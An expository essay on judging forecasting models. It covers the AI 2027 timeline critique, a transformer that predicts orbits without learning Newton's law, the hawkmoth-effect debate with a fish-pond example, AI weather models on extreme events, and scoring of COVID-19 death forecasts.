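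In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the forecasters agreed that people can draw many different lines through the data. They paid $500 each to titotal and another critic, Peter Johnson, for finding mistakes. Fixing these mistakes and making some smaller changes of their own moved the median date in the time-horizon version from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

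But they kept the accelerating curve and said they should have given it more weight. One of their reasons is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which exponential growth never reaches. They also argue that going from one-minute to two-minute tasks takes more new skills than going from 1,000-year to 2,000-year tasks, because very long tasks depend mostly on planning and noticing mistakes, and a system that can do these for a thousand years can probably do them for two thousand.

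Because several curves fit the data, the forecasters need an argument of this kind, about the mechanism. This argument supports acceleration at some point, but it doesn't establish when the acceleration starts or why each doubling should take 10% less time than the last. The forecasters also conceded in their original write-up that infinite horizons might never occur under METR's definition, which is based on how often a system succeeds rather than whether it beats people.

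titotal had also run the model backwards from 2025 and found that it matched the past poorly. The forecasters' reply blamed this mostly on a bug. With the bug fixed, the accelerating curve matched past horizons much better, while the exponential did worse. They admitted that this was luck, because they had not checked it before publishing.

*Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts* traces much of the disagreement to how closely a model should have to match past data, and argues that the critic, titotal, sometimes demands too close a match. When many curves fit the data equally well, a good fit is only weak evidence for any one of them, though a bad fit is still a reason to doubt a curve.

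The forecasters argue more broadly that people have to make decisions that depend on when powerful AI arrives, and that a flawed model plus intuition is better than intuition alone. *The practical value of flawed models* also defends using such models, though its author had tried the forecasters' simulation with the probability of the accelerating curve set to about zero. This is a fair defence of building models, but it doesn't help anyone choose between two that fit equally well.

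### Predicting orbits without gravity

The ambiguity can persist even with far more data than a few dozen AI systems provide. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar problem in a neural network trained on ten million simulated solar systems.

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses and could predict them very well, but his geometry applied only to orbits. Isaac Newton's laws gave the same ellipses and also covered forces and much else. With this comparison in mind, the researchers wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn something like Newton's laws.

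Each simulated system had a sun and up to ten planets. The researchers left out the planets' tiny pull on one another and recorded positions at intervals of either a week or six months. They trained a transformer with 109 million parameters, the type of network behind today's language models, to predict the next entry in each sequence of coordinates.

The network predicted planets' positions in new solar systems with an R² above 0.9999, where 1 is perfect. The researchers compared it with a baseline that assumes each planet stays where it is. One step ahead, the network's squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than the baseline's, and 100 steps ahead, about 1,000 times smaller.

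To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues built a test they call an inductive bias probe. A learner's inductive bias is its tendency to fill gaps in the data one way rather than another. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies determine what happens next. Together, these quantities are called the state. The researchers made 100 small data sets in which the right answer was always a simple function of the state. They further trained a separate copy of the network on each data set, then had each copy predict the answers for orbits outside its set.

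If the network relied on the state, each copy would give similar answers for two orbits in similar states. For comparison, the researchers used an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state directly. The network often gave similar answers for orbits in very different states and different answers for orbits in nearly the same state.

They also tested it on gravity itself. In Newton's law, the force between two masses m₁ and m₂ at a distance r is

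F = G m₁m₂/r²

where G is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces on the planets of our own solar system, and it predicted the rest badly. Next they trained it on the strengths of the forces in thousands of other systems. They ran its predictions through a symbolic regression, a program that searches for a formula to match a set of numbers. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, and none of them was Newton's. One was

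F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁))

which does not contain the distance at all. From the oracle's predictions, the same program recovered Newton's law all five times.

One objection is that a planet's own mass has almost no effect on its orbit around a much heavier sun, so the network could learn almost nothing about that mass from the orbits, while the oracle received it directly. The researchers partly addressed this by giving the network two force readings from each system in the test, which left distance as the only quantity that varied within a system. They also trained a second network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, but the resulting formula, F ∝ m₁/e^r, was wrong too. In the test on our solar system, they scaled each planet's forces so that the largest was 1, which removes the planet's mass from the problem, and the network still did badly.

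The strange formulas are also easy to over-interpret. The symbolic regression returned the best formula it could build from sums, products, sines, cosines, exponentials and reciprocals, whatever numbers it received. If the predictions are inaccurate, it will probably produce an odd formula, and a different one for each sample. The five formulas show that the network's predictions do not follow Newton's law, but not that the network contains five laws of its own. The paper says only that it behaves as if it did.

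Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that the probe can test only a candidate someone has thought of. It can show that the network does not rely on Newton's state, but not what the network relies on instead.

Five types of network, trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, chose a legal next move at least 99% of the time. When researchers trained them further to reproduce the whole board, the networks' reconstructions often contained mistakes but still allowed exactly the right set of legal moves. Many different boards allow the same moves, so a network trained only to predict moves becomes a lossy model, which keeps what the task requires without having to distinguish between those boards.

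A smaller test covered three language models current in mid-2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five solar systems, the models received an orbit of 450 positions with ten force values and had to fill in the remaining forces. Most of the results were poor. But the instructions did not identify the numbers as forces, so a model that had learned Newton's law could still fail to connect it to the task.

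The paper also cites a more successful experiment by Lemos and colleagues (2023), who built Newton's laws of motion into their network and then recovered his law of gravity from orbital data. Knowledge of the subject can thus narrow the choice between models when the data alone do not.

### Simplicity and elegance

When two models fit equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one, and METR has some evidence that this can work. Its standard method estimates a separate slope for every AI system, while one of eleven alternatives used a single slope for all of them. To compare the methods, METR repeatedly left out one family of similar tasks, fitted each method to the rest and predicted the results it had left out. The single-slope method predicted best because the separate slopes had added more noise than information.

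This advantage may not extend beyond the range of the data. The exponential is the simplest model of the duckweed because it has no ceiling to estimate, but by week 15 it overestimates the duckweed in the smaller pond by a factor of 34. titotal agrees with METR's decision not to fit anything more complicated than an exponential to eleven data points. That is sensible with so few points, but having little data doesn't make the exponential more likely to continue. Counting parameters doesn't help to choose between titotal's two accelerating curves either, since both have three.

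Vafa and colleagues motivate their probe with David Wolpert's theorem that, roughly, no learning method beats another on average if every possible pattern is equally likely. A preference for simple models therefore helps only where simple models tend to be right, and sloppiness may be one reason they often are.

Elegance and apparent rigour are weaker guides, and they can mislead experts. *Against the METR graph*, published in the AI publication *Transformer*, argues that flawed research can win expert approval if it lends "a sheen of rigor" to a story that people already accept. AI 2027's accelerating curve had this advantage, as it came with simulations and detailed appendices. But the write-up omitted the equation from which readers could have seen that the curve reaches infinity.

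The best-known argument on the other side comes from a 1960 essay by the physicist Eugene Wigner about the "unreasonable effectiveness" of mathematics in the natural sciences. Wigner noted that Newton could check his law of gravity only to within about 4%, yet it later proved accurate to better than one part in a million. Mathematicians had also developed complex numbers long before physicists needed them for quantum mechanics. But Wigner also pointed out that some theories known to be false give amazingly accurate results.

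His examples are real, but they are open to the LessWrong commenter's objection that people seldom hear about the failures. Kepler also had a beautiful model that failed. In 1596 he proposed that the five regular solids, nested inside one another, set the distances between the six planets then known. The model roughly matched the distances and explained why there were exactly six planets, but astronomers have since found two more.

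Suppose that 20 out of every 1,000 elegant models are good, and 5 out of every 1,000 clumsy ones. An elegant model is then four times as likely to be good, which is a sound reason to try it first, but its chance of being good is still only 2%. A historian who studies equal numbers of both kinds and collects only the good ones will find that 80% of them are elegant, and could easily mistake that 80% for the chance that an elegant model is good.

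## What small errors in the equations do to predictions

Even a good model has slightly wrong equations, because a lossy model always leaves something out. The bus inspector's timetable was off by a minute or so and still got people to work, but a nearly right model does not always give nearly right predictions. *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Frigg, Bradley and colleagues, 2014) uses the term "closeness-to-goodness link" for the natural expectation that it does, and presents a small example in which the link fails.

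### One fish too many

The example is a pond of fast-breeding fish. Let ρ be the number of fish divided by the largest number the pond could hold, so ρ is always between 0 and 1. The model calculates next week's value from this week's:

ρ(t+1) = 4ρ(t)(1 − ρ(t))

This equation, called the logistic map, is related to the duckweed's S-shaped curve, but it moves in weekly jumps, and from almost any start the fish population never settles down. A nearly empty pond almost quadruples its population in a week, and a nearly full one loses most of its fish.

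Suppose the pond can hold 1,000 fish, and someone counts 200 when there are really 201. The second and third columns of this table come from the same equation and differ only by that one fish. (The calculation keeps fractions of a fish, and the table rounds them.)

| Week | Model, from 200 fish | Model, from 201 fish | True equation, from 200 fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 640 | 642 | 635 |
| 2 | 922 | 919 | 925 |
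| 3 | 289 | 298 | 272 |
| 4 | 822 | 837 | 790 |
| 5 | 585 | 546 | 660 |
| 6 | 971 | 992 | 896 |
| 7 | 113 | 33 | 370 |
| 8 | 402 | 129 | 931 |

Under this equation, a small error doubles every week on average, so a miscount of one fish grows to an error of about 250 fish in eight weeks. This sensitivity to the starting state is better known as the butterfly effect.

Forecasters run the model from many slightly different starting states, all compatible with the measurements, and use the share of runs that end in each outcome as its probability. If 700 of 1,000 runs end with the pond more than half full, the forecast for that outcome is 70%. In *Model Error and Ensemble Forecasting*, Bradley, Frigg and colleagues tested such probabilities by letting simulated gamblers bet against them. When the model's equation was the true one, the gamblers made no large and consistent gains.

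### A slightly wrong equation

Now suppose the fish really follow a different equation, which the forecaster doesn't know:

ρ(t+1) = (1 − ε) × 4ρ(t)(1 − ρ(t)) + ε × (16/5) × ρ(t)(1 − 2ρ(t)² + ρ(t)³)

Frigg and colleagues set ε to 0.1. The equation is less complicated than it looks. If m is the model's forecast for next week, 4ρ(1 − ρ), some algebra turns the true equation into

ρ(t+1) = m − 0.02m(1 − m)

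So the true population is never more than 2% below the model's one-week forecast. The gap is widest when m is 0.5, where it reaches 0.005, or five fish in a pond of 1,000, which is probably less than the error in counting them.

The last column of the table shows the true population. The model stays within about 30 fish of it for four weeks, but in week eight it gives 402 fish when there are 931, even though it started from exactly the right number. How soon the model's error becomes large depends on the starting population. When both start at 300 fish, they are still only about 100 apart in week eight, but by week 11 the model gives 166 and the true number is 905.

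Running the model from many starting values does not fix this, because every run uses the same wrong equation. Frigg and colleagues chose 1,024 starting values compatible with the true one, ran each of them under both equations, and counted how many runs ended in each of 32 ranges of ρ to get probabilities. The two sets of probabilities overlapped fairly well after two and four weeks, but hardly at all after eight. By then the true equation still gave sensible probabilities, while the model gave high probabilities to outcomes that did not happen and very low ones to those that did.

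To check that they had not picked an unlucky start, they repeated the calculation with 2,048 different ones. They measured the mismatch by relative entropy, summed over the 32 ranges:

S = Σ p(model) × ln( p(model) / p(true) )

This measure is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical, and in this set-up it could not exceed about 10.4. The first example scored 8.23. Almost half of the 2,048 cases scored 7 or more, and the model's probabilities agreed with the true ones in only about a quarter. Bradley and colleagues describe the results a little more mildly, with about a third of the cases as bad as the first example, a third less dramatic and a third fairly close. A real forecaster could not tell the good cases from the bad ones, because that would require the true equation.

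Even the model's four-week forecasts, whose probabilities looked fine, were unreliable enough to lose money for an imaginary casino that used them to set its odds. The casino paid four times the stake, for example, on an outcome with a forecast probability of 25%. Nine gamblers started with £1,000 each, and each bet a tenth of their money on every outcome within one band of probabilities. They knew nothing that the casino did not. After 2,500 rounds, seven of them had at least ten times their original money and two were bankrupt. The researchers then ran 2,048 casinos with £1 million each, one for each start. Most went bust after a few rounds, and none survived beyond the 40th.

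Small probabilities help explain how the casino could lose so much money using four-week forecasts that looked good. If it thinks an outcome has a 1 in 500 chance when the true chance is 1 in 50, its estimate is off by less than two percentage points. But it pays out £500 on each winning £1 bet, so it loses an average of £9 on every £1 bet on that outcome. An insurer who underestimates the chance of a rare flood has the same problem.

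### The hawkmoth effect

Frigg and colleagues use Erica Thompson's term "hawkmoth effect" for the way a small error in a model's equations can ruin a forecast. They concluded that such errors limit prediction more than the butterfly effect does, because forecasters have no comparable remedy for them. They argued that averaging over many different equations would not work, since nobody can list all the possible equations or say how probable each one is.

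The researchers did not want to abandon imperfect models, which can still explain how a system works. One tentative suggestion was that the casino should never set odds based on a probability below some minimum. With a minimum of 0.05, only two gamblers still made money, and with 0.2 none did. Odds set this way no longer correspond to probabilities that add up to 1, and the researchers left open how to make decisions with them.

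They claimed more broadly that anyone who uses a nonlinear model for prediction must first argue that it is immune to the effect. They had in mind projects such as UKCP09, a set of British climate projections detailed enough to include the hottest day in central London in 2080. They added that none of this casts doubt on human-caused climate change, for which there is other evidence.

### The case against it

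In *An Antidote for Hawkmoths*, Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg (2018) accept that small structural differences sometimes ruin a forecast. Seven to ten days before Hurricane Sandy hit New York, for example, a European weather model predicted its landfall very accurately, while an American one predicted that the storm would head out to sea. But they deny that nonlinear models usually behave this way, or that anyone has shown mathematically that they do.

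Their first theorem shows that if a model's values stay within limits, any other function with limited values can be mixed into it, and the largest one-step error can be made as small as anyone likes by adding little enough of that function. The pond's true equation is a mixture of this kind, with 90% of the model and 10% of another function. Since the added function can be anything within limits, some equations close to the logistic map will behave wildly and others will follow it for as long as anyone checks. Finding one of the wild ones does not show that they are common. Miscounting by one fish is an ordinary mistake, but Frigg and colleagues gave no evidence that modellers ordinarily make mistakes like the one in the pond model.

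A second theorem shows that polynomials with large coefficients can stay almost at zero everywhere between 0 and 1, because their terms nearly cancel. The difference between the pond's two equations is an example:

model − truth = 0.08ρ − 0.4ρ² + 0.64ρ³ − 0.32ρ⁴

One coefficient is as large as 0.64, but the total never exceeds 0.005 when ρ is between 0 and 1. At ρ = 3, the two equations differ by 12. Nabergall and his co-workers conclude that the example is doubly atypical because it makes a large change look small.

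The first theorem is a stronger objection than the second. A pond cannot hold three times its maximum, so how the equations behave at that level hardly matters. Within the possible range, the equations are close in other ways too. Their slopes, for instance, never differ by more than 0.08, while the model's slope runs from 4 to −4. The pond is therefore a fairer example of a small error than the second theorem suggests. But it is only one example, and the logistic map is at its most chaotic with a factor of 4.

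A misprint probably explains a discrepancy that the critics found in another publication by Frigg's group. That publication gives a slightly different true equation with the same stated one-step error, 0.005, but the error is really 0.04. Flipping two signs turns the equation into the original. The critics instead took the discrepancy as a sign that the one-step error is an artificial measure of closeness.

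Besides the pond example, Frigg and colleagues used an argument about structural stability to support their general claim. A system is structurally stable, roughly, if its possible histories change only a little when its equation changes a little. In 1966 the mathematician Stephen Smale proved that some systems are not structurally stable and cannot even be approximated by systems that are. Frigg's team inferred that modellers should not assume stability, and that forecast probabilities would tend to drift away from the true ones. They admitted that they knew of no rigorous proof of the second inference.

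Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg object that structural stability is an extremely demanding guarantee. It requires every sufficiently close equation to give histories that can be smoothly stretched into the original ones, so one exception is enough to break it. Its absence doesn't show how large errors will be or how fast they will grow. In the butterfly effect, by contrast, errors grow large from almost every nearby starting point. The critics' best example is the solar system, which is not structurally stable even though astronomers predict it extremely well. The usual definition doesn't even cover the pond, because it requires each state to have only one possible predecessor, and in the logistic map densities of 0.3 and 0.7 both lead to 0.84.

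This is a strong reply to the general argument, though it may go slightly too far. Lam (2021), in *Climate modelling and structural stability*, points out that a model without structural stability can differ from its target system in its long-run pattern of behaviour, and that this difference can make its projections useless even if nobody can quantify it. He also notes that Smale's theorem allows whole classes of climate models to be stable. On his reading, both sides agree that structural error is a real worry in certain cases, and disagree mainly about how widely the worry applies and how structural stability is relevant to it. Frigg and Smith (2022), in *An ineffective antidote for hawkmoths*, maintain that the criticisms fail.

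### Why weather forecasts work anyway

Weather models have much larger structural errors than the pond model. For example, they divide the atmosphere into boxes and have to approximate anything smaller than a box, including many clouds. Their forecasts are still useful, so a small structural error does not necessarily make a model's predictions worthless.

Nabergall and colleagues report that when meteorologists and climate scientists make small changes to a model's structure, the results usually change little. They also report that most of the error growth in weather forecasts comes from the models' structure rather than from errors in measuring the starting state. They concede that in many cases structural error therefore ruins a forecast sooner than the butterfly effect does, which gives some support to the idea of a hawkmoth effect. But modellers can reduce structural errors. Forecasts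 have improved quickly, partly because measurements are better but in large part because modellers represent atmospheric processes better. In weather forecasting, then, equations closer to the truth have generally given better predictions.

The pond suggests one reason. The wrong equation gave fairly good probabilities for two and four weeks, so a forecaster who stops early enough will avoid the worst of the error. A less precise count of the fish would probably have helped as well, because the forecast probabilities would have covered a wider range from the start, and a mistake of five fish would have mattered less compared with the uncertainty already in the forecast.

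Climate projections extend much further ahead, but Winsberg and Goodwin argue that most of them concern long-run averages and do not depend on the starting state. *An antidote for hawkmoths* (Nabergall, Navas and Winsberg, 2017), an earlier version of the rebuttal, cites this argument. The pond example also offers some support for it. After 16 and 32 weeks, the two equations gave similar probabilities again, because the starting state no longer affected them. Frigg and colleagues reply that the probabilities from other pairs of equations may not become similar again, and that a changing climate has no fixed long-run pattern to settle into.

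The pond example refutes the general rule that a model close to the truth gives good predictions. A model can be almost perfect one step ahead, start from the correct state and still give disastrous odds eight steps later, and testing it one step at a time would not reveal this. The wider claim, that the slightest structural error compromises nonlinear models in general, fails in light of the rebuttal, and without it there is much less reason to demand that modellers prove their models immune. The critics' alternative is to find out case by case how far ahead each model can predict. Weather forecasters can do this because they can compare their forecasts with what happens. Nobody can make that comparison in time for a projection of the hottest day in 2080, so the warning about structural error remains stronger there.

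### Outside the fitted range

The pond model was slightly wrong almost everywhere. A model can also be accurate wherever anyone has tested it and badly wrong elsewhere. The exponential forecast for the duckweed, for example, worked well until the plants began to run out of room.

This is a failure under distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which people test a model and those in which they use it. (People who extrapolate from today's AI systems to more capable ones run the same risk.) AI weather models are a good place to look for it because they learn from records of past weather instead of solving physical equations. The equations of motion apply to a storm of any strength, but a model trained only on records may have no relevant data for a storm stronger than any in those records.

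Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* A grey swan is a possible event so rare that the records may not contain one. Waiting for such a storm could take decades, so they trained AI weather models without the strongest tropical cyclones and then tested them on severe ones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) groups this study with work by Zhang and colleagues (2026) on record-breaking weather, and reports that such evaluations exposed substantial shortcomings and raised the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions their training data represent well.

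An event can be new to one region and familiar in another, so a model might still learn about it from elsewhere. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (2026) cites a follow-up by Sun, Hassanzadeh and others on the 2024 rain in Dubai, which was unprecedented there. The follow-up concerns predicting such regional extremes by "translocation", which presumably means that a model applies what it learned from similar weather in other places. If that works, an event that is new to its region isn't necessarily "outside the training data", and a storm that breaks the record for one coast may be easier to predict than one that breaks the record for the whole world.

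A storm's path can also be unusual. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) examined how Pangu-Weather, a Chinese AI model, forecast unusual cyclone tracks between 2020 and 2024. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone tracks better overall than physics-based models did, but it did worse on the rare storms that turn suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. Because these storms are rare, an average over all cyclones hides this weakness, even though a sudden turn is when people in the storm's new path most need a forecast.

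Newer AI models do well on cyclones in general. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* compared three of them, GenCast, FourCastNet 3 and FGN, on 178 tropical cyclones. Both operational AI models in the study gave better probability forecasts than a leading physics-based system, and their advantage was larger near cyclones than globally. This is consistent with the study by Sun and his co-workers, who had deliberately removed the strongest storms from the training data. A model trained on decades of cyclones can be very good at forecasting ordinary ones, but its score on 178 cyclones is weak evidence of how well it would forecast a storm stronger than any on record.

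## How repeated forecasts sort good models from bad

In the fish-pond example, every casino that took its odds from the slightly wrong model was out of business by the 40th round. These failures quickly showed that the model was unreliable, even to people who didn't know the true equation. People who can compare enough predictions with what happens can drop a bad model without understanding why it fails.

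### The procedure

Suppose the bus company wants a rule for telling passengers each morning whether the 8 o'clock bus will reach the tenth stop in time for the 8:35 connection. It must list every rule it is willing to consider before the test begins, so that every prediction is out-of-sample. The inspector writes down each rule's prediction before the bus leaves, so that nobody can adjust a prediction afterwards or forget the ones that failed.

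Next she scores the predictions. If the rules give only yes-or-no answers, she can count mistakes. If they give probabilities, she can use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. A 70% forecast that passengers will make the connection scores 0.09 if they make it and 0.49 if they miss it. A forecaster who believes the chance is 70% can expect an average score of 0.21 by saying so and 0.30 by claiming to be certain they will make it. Statisticians call the Brier score proper because forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe.

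A model should be compared with a baseline, a simple prediction it must beat to show that it adds anything. If a bus makes its connection nine days in ten, a rule that predicts "yes" every morning is right 90% of the time. Replacing it with a sophisticated rule that is right 88% of the time would make the forecasts less accurate.

Finally, the company discards or repairs the rules that did badly. A repaired rule is a new candidate, so the days used to find the old fault no longer count as a test of the repaired version.

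### How many checks it takes

The LessWrong commenter claimed that every good model has a million bad look-alikes. A standard result in learning theory, the mathematics of learning from examples, shows that the inspector could test even a million candidates in less than a year.

Let H be the list of candidate rules and |H| the number of rules on it. Call a rule bad if it is wrong on more than a fraction ε of days, and suppose the inspector strikes out each rule at its first mistake. A bad rule survives one day with a probability below 1 − ε. It survives m independent days with a probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is never more than e^(−εm). Even if every rule on the list is bad, the chance that any of them survives is therefore less than |H| × e^(−εm). To keep that chance at or below δ, the inspector needs

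m ≥ (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

With a million rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this gives (13.8 + 3.0)/0.1, or about 170 checks. After roughly eight months of working days, the inspector can be 95% confident that no rule still on her list is wrong more than one day in ten. If all million rules were wrong exactly one day in ten, an average of about 122,000 would remain after 20 days, about 27 after 100 days, and 0.02 after 170 days.

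The number of candidates matters so little because only its logarithm appears in the formula. A billion rules would need only about 70 more days than a million. Greater precision takes many more days, since ruling out every rule that is wrong more than one day in a hundred would take almost 1,700. Even a single candidate needs 30 checks when ε is 0.1. So if the commenter is right about the million look-alikes, the serious obstacle is a shortage of checks rather than the number of candidates.

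The formula assumes that the inspector fixes the list in advance and that the checks are independent. Wet days come in runs, so 170 consecutive mornings may provide only as much evidence as a much smaller number of independent ones.

The formula also doesn't guarantee that the list contains a good rule. If every model is sometimes wrong, striking out each one at its first mistake will eventually empty the list. In practice, forecasters instead record how often each model is wrong. A related formula, m ≥ ln(2|H|/δ)/(2ε²), gives the number of checks needed to measure every candidate's error rate to within ε. For the same million rules and the same values of ε and δ, that is about 880 checks.

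The most important assumption is that the model is checked under the conditions in which people will use it. If the company changes the route in the ninth month, that is a distribution shift, and eight months of perfect forecasts don't guarantee accurate forecasts for the new route.

### A century of weather forecasts

Weather forecasters can check their predictions more often than almost anyone, but the first forecast of the modern kind failed badly. In a book published in 1922, Lewis Fry Richardson calculated by hand how the air pressure at a point in Bavaria would change over six hours. The calculation took him more than six weeks, according to the Met Office's *Celebrating 100 years of scientific forecasting*. He got a rise of 145 hectopascals, about a seventh of normal air pressure at sea level. The actual pressure was nearly steady, according to *American Scientist*.

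A failed forecast shows that something is wrong but not what. Richardson's time steps were too long, which makes errors grow from one step to the next. This is a popular explanation for his failed forecast, but it can't be the cause because he took only one step. Richardson blamed errors in his wind data. Later he also suspected his equation for conservation of mass, and wrote in a note for a second edition that it "must be eliminated". Max Margules had shown in 1904 that calculating pressure changes from this equation is extremely error-prone.

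In *From Richardson to early numerical weather prediction*, Lynch describes repeating the forecast on a computer. With Richardson's method and data, he got almost exactly Richardson's result. Winds and pressures are close to balance in the real atmosphere, but they were not in Richardson's starting data, so his equations produced large, fast waves that did not exist. When Lynch filtered the data to restore the balance, the same method gave a pressure fall of 0.9 hectopascals. The main fault was in the starting data, and it would have been a mistake to discard the equation, which most computer forecasts still use.

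A team based in Princeton made the first computer forecasts in 1950, using a model that treated the atmosphere as a single layer. Four one-day forecasts reasonably resembled what happened. The team then tried models with two and three layers on a severe storm that had struck on Thanksgiving Day that year. After some tuning, these models reproduced the storm fairly well, and the main problem of forecasting seemed solved.

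Lynch calls this success "something of a fluke". The early multi-layer models consistently did worse than the single-layer one, which forecasters chose when they began regular computer forecasts in 1958. On paper, the models with more layers were closer to the truth. Someone who had judged them by their realism, or by that one famous storm, would have picked the wrong model. (Today's models have many layers and better equations.)

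Forecasters now check their predictions against the weather every day. One common measure uses the height at which air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals, about five kilometres up. Forecasters subtract the normal height for the time of year from both the forecast and the observed height, then calculate how well the differences correlate. The subtraction ensures that they get no credit for knowing that January is colder than July. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, describe forecasts with correlations above 60% as useful and those with correlations above 80% as highly accurate.

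Bauer and colleagues report that forecasts three to ten days ahead had been improving by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. Simmons and Hollingsworth, in *Some aspects of the improvement in skill of numerical weather prediction*, had measured a similar gain in the northern hemisphere over an earlier decade. Bauer and colleagues think weather prediction has a fundamental advantage over many other sciences because its forecasts are checked every day, worldwide, so researchers can find out whether a change to a model helps.

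Daily checks also show how far ahead a model's forecasts are useful. Thompson and Smith (2019) report in *Escape from model-land* that if forecasters ran a detailed weather model for a whole year, its forecast for a date next year would contain less information than a simple record of past temperatures at that time of year. Forecasters therefore stop the model long before then.

### AI models on the same scores

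When AI weather models arrived, forecasters already had scores, archives and a strong physics-based model to compare them with. Without these, the AI models could have been very hard to judge, because they contain no equations of motion for a physicist to inspect and many teams built them within a few years.

By 2023 AI models were predicting the tracks of cyclones more accurately than the leading physics-based model, but their strength less accurately, according to a summary in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026). On 25 February 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) began running its own AI model every day beside its physics-based one, and reported gains of up to 20% on many measures (ECMWF, 2025). That July it added an ensemble of 51 AI forecasts with slightly different conditions,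 and again reported gains of up to 20%, including for surface temperature (ECMWF, 2025).

ECMWF's annual check confirmed most of this. Haiden and Chevallier, in *Forecast performance 2025*, found that the AI models typically reduced errors by 5–15% in forecasts several days ahead. For rain, the improvement amounted to half a day to a day of extra warning. The AI models also predicted the positions of tropical cyclones more accurately, but they made the storms too weak, so their errors in storm strength were generally larger than those of the physics-based model. ECMWF runs both kinds of model, so a forecaster can prefer the AI models for a storm's path and the physics-based model for its strength.

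Developers have also used the scores to fix their models. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) describes a new version whose outputs must stay within physical limits. This change substantially improved its rain forecasts.

Scientists still disagree about how well AI models predict extreme weather. Zhang and colleagues tested several leading AI models on weather that broke local records in 2018 and 2020, and found that ECMWF's physics-based model did better. The 2020 data alone contained about 249,000 heat, cold and wind records, according to Physics World. In the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes*, Zhang explains that the AI models were trained on data from 1979 to 2017 and that their forecasts tended to stay within the extremes of that period, "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

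Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair. The AI models in it give a single number, and training them to minimise squared error makes that number an average of the possible outcomes. Suppose tomorrow is equally likely to reach 30°C or 40°C, and the local record is 38°C. The average is 35°C, so such a model never predicts a record. A single run of a physics-based model might give 40°C half the time. It would then catch about half of the records but also raise a false alarm on half of the cooler days, and a comparison that scores only record-breaking days leaves out those false alarms.

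Wessel and his co-workers therefore compared ensembles, which give probabilities, and scored their forecasts over land for every day of 2022. They tested two AI models, GenCast and FGN, against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble of 50 runs. They also tested a version of that ensemble with a standard statistical correction based on its errors in earlier years.

| Ensemble | Brier score for heat records, three days ahead | Heat records above every run |
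|---|---|---|
| Physics-based | (baseline) | 39–45% |
| Physics-based, corrected | 14% better | 9–16% |
| GenCast | 21% better | 11–21% |
| FGN | 24% better | 9–17% |

The ranges in the last column cover forecasts from half a day to five days ahead. The simple correction removed the physics-based ensemble's disadvantage in missed records, but not in the Brier score, partly because the corrected forecasts predicted too many records.

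Forecasters usually check models against an analysis, a map of past weather that combines measurements with a model, but analyses can disagree about whether a record occurred. For 2022, one analysis contained 795,818 cases of record heat and another contained 622,799, but only 317,268 cases appeared in both. The AI models clearly won when checked against the first analysis. Against the second, the results were mixed, and the physics-based ensemble sometimes had the better Brier score for records.

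The researchers then checked the forecasts against measurements from 5,778 weather stations. The AI models again did better than the physics-based one, improving the Brier score for records by 7–19%, but every ensemble did much worse than in the table. About half of the station records were hotter than any forecast in the AI ensembles, and 62–63% were hotter than any in the physics-based ensemble.

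This is good evidence that the best AI ensembles now predict record heat better than the physics-based ensemble of 2022 did, but it covers only one year and one kind of weather. Wessel and colleagues say it does not rule out a ceiling of the kind Zhang describes, and they leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rain. The dispute is still narrower than in most fields, because both sides agree on what a forecast is, can check their forecasts against the same records, and are arguing about which score to use.

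### Forecasting deaths from COVID-19

Weather forecasters had decades to sort their models, but epidemiologists had to compare dozens of new ones during the COVID-19 pandemic. In April 2020 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and a laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst launched the COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which collected forecasts every week. By May 2022 it held more than 92 million predictions from over 90 teams and 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*.

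Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality*, scored forecasts of weekly deaths up to four weeks ahead. The evaluation covered 79 weeks, from April 2020 to October 2021, and included the 28 models with complete forecasts for at least 60% of those weeks. Some models simulated how the infection spreads, while others mostly extended recent trends. Many also used data on people's movements, hospital admissions or the make-up of the population.

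Each forecast consisted of a median and a series of ranges, such as a range with a 50% chance of containing the true number of deaths. If a range runs from l to u and has a probability of 1 − α, its score is

(u − l) + (2/α) × (distance by which the outcome falls outside the range)

Suppose a team gives a 50% range of 40 to 60 deaths, and 30 people die. The width of the range adds 20 points, and missing it by 10 deaths adds (2/0.5) × 10 = 40, for a total of 60. A more cautious team with a range of 20 to 80 also scores 60, all from the width. Lower scores are better, so teams can't win by being vague or overconfident. The weighted interval score combines eleven such ranges with the error of the median.

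The baseline predicted that next week's deaths would equal last week's, with a range based on past weekly changes. The 28 models include this baseline and a combined forecast that the Hub made from the others. The combined forecast had less error than the baseline, and so did 17 of the remaining 26 models, about two-thirds. Three of those 17 beat the baseline by 2% or less, and the worst of the 26 had more than three times the baseline's error.

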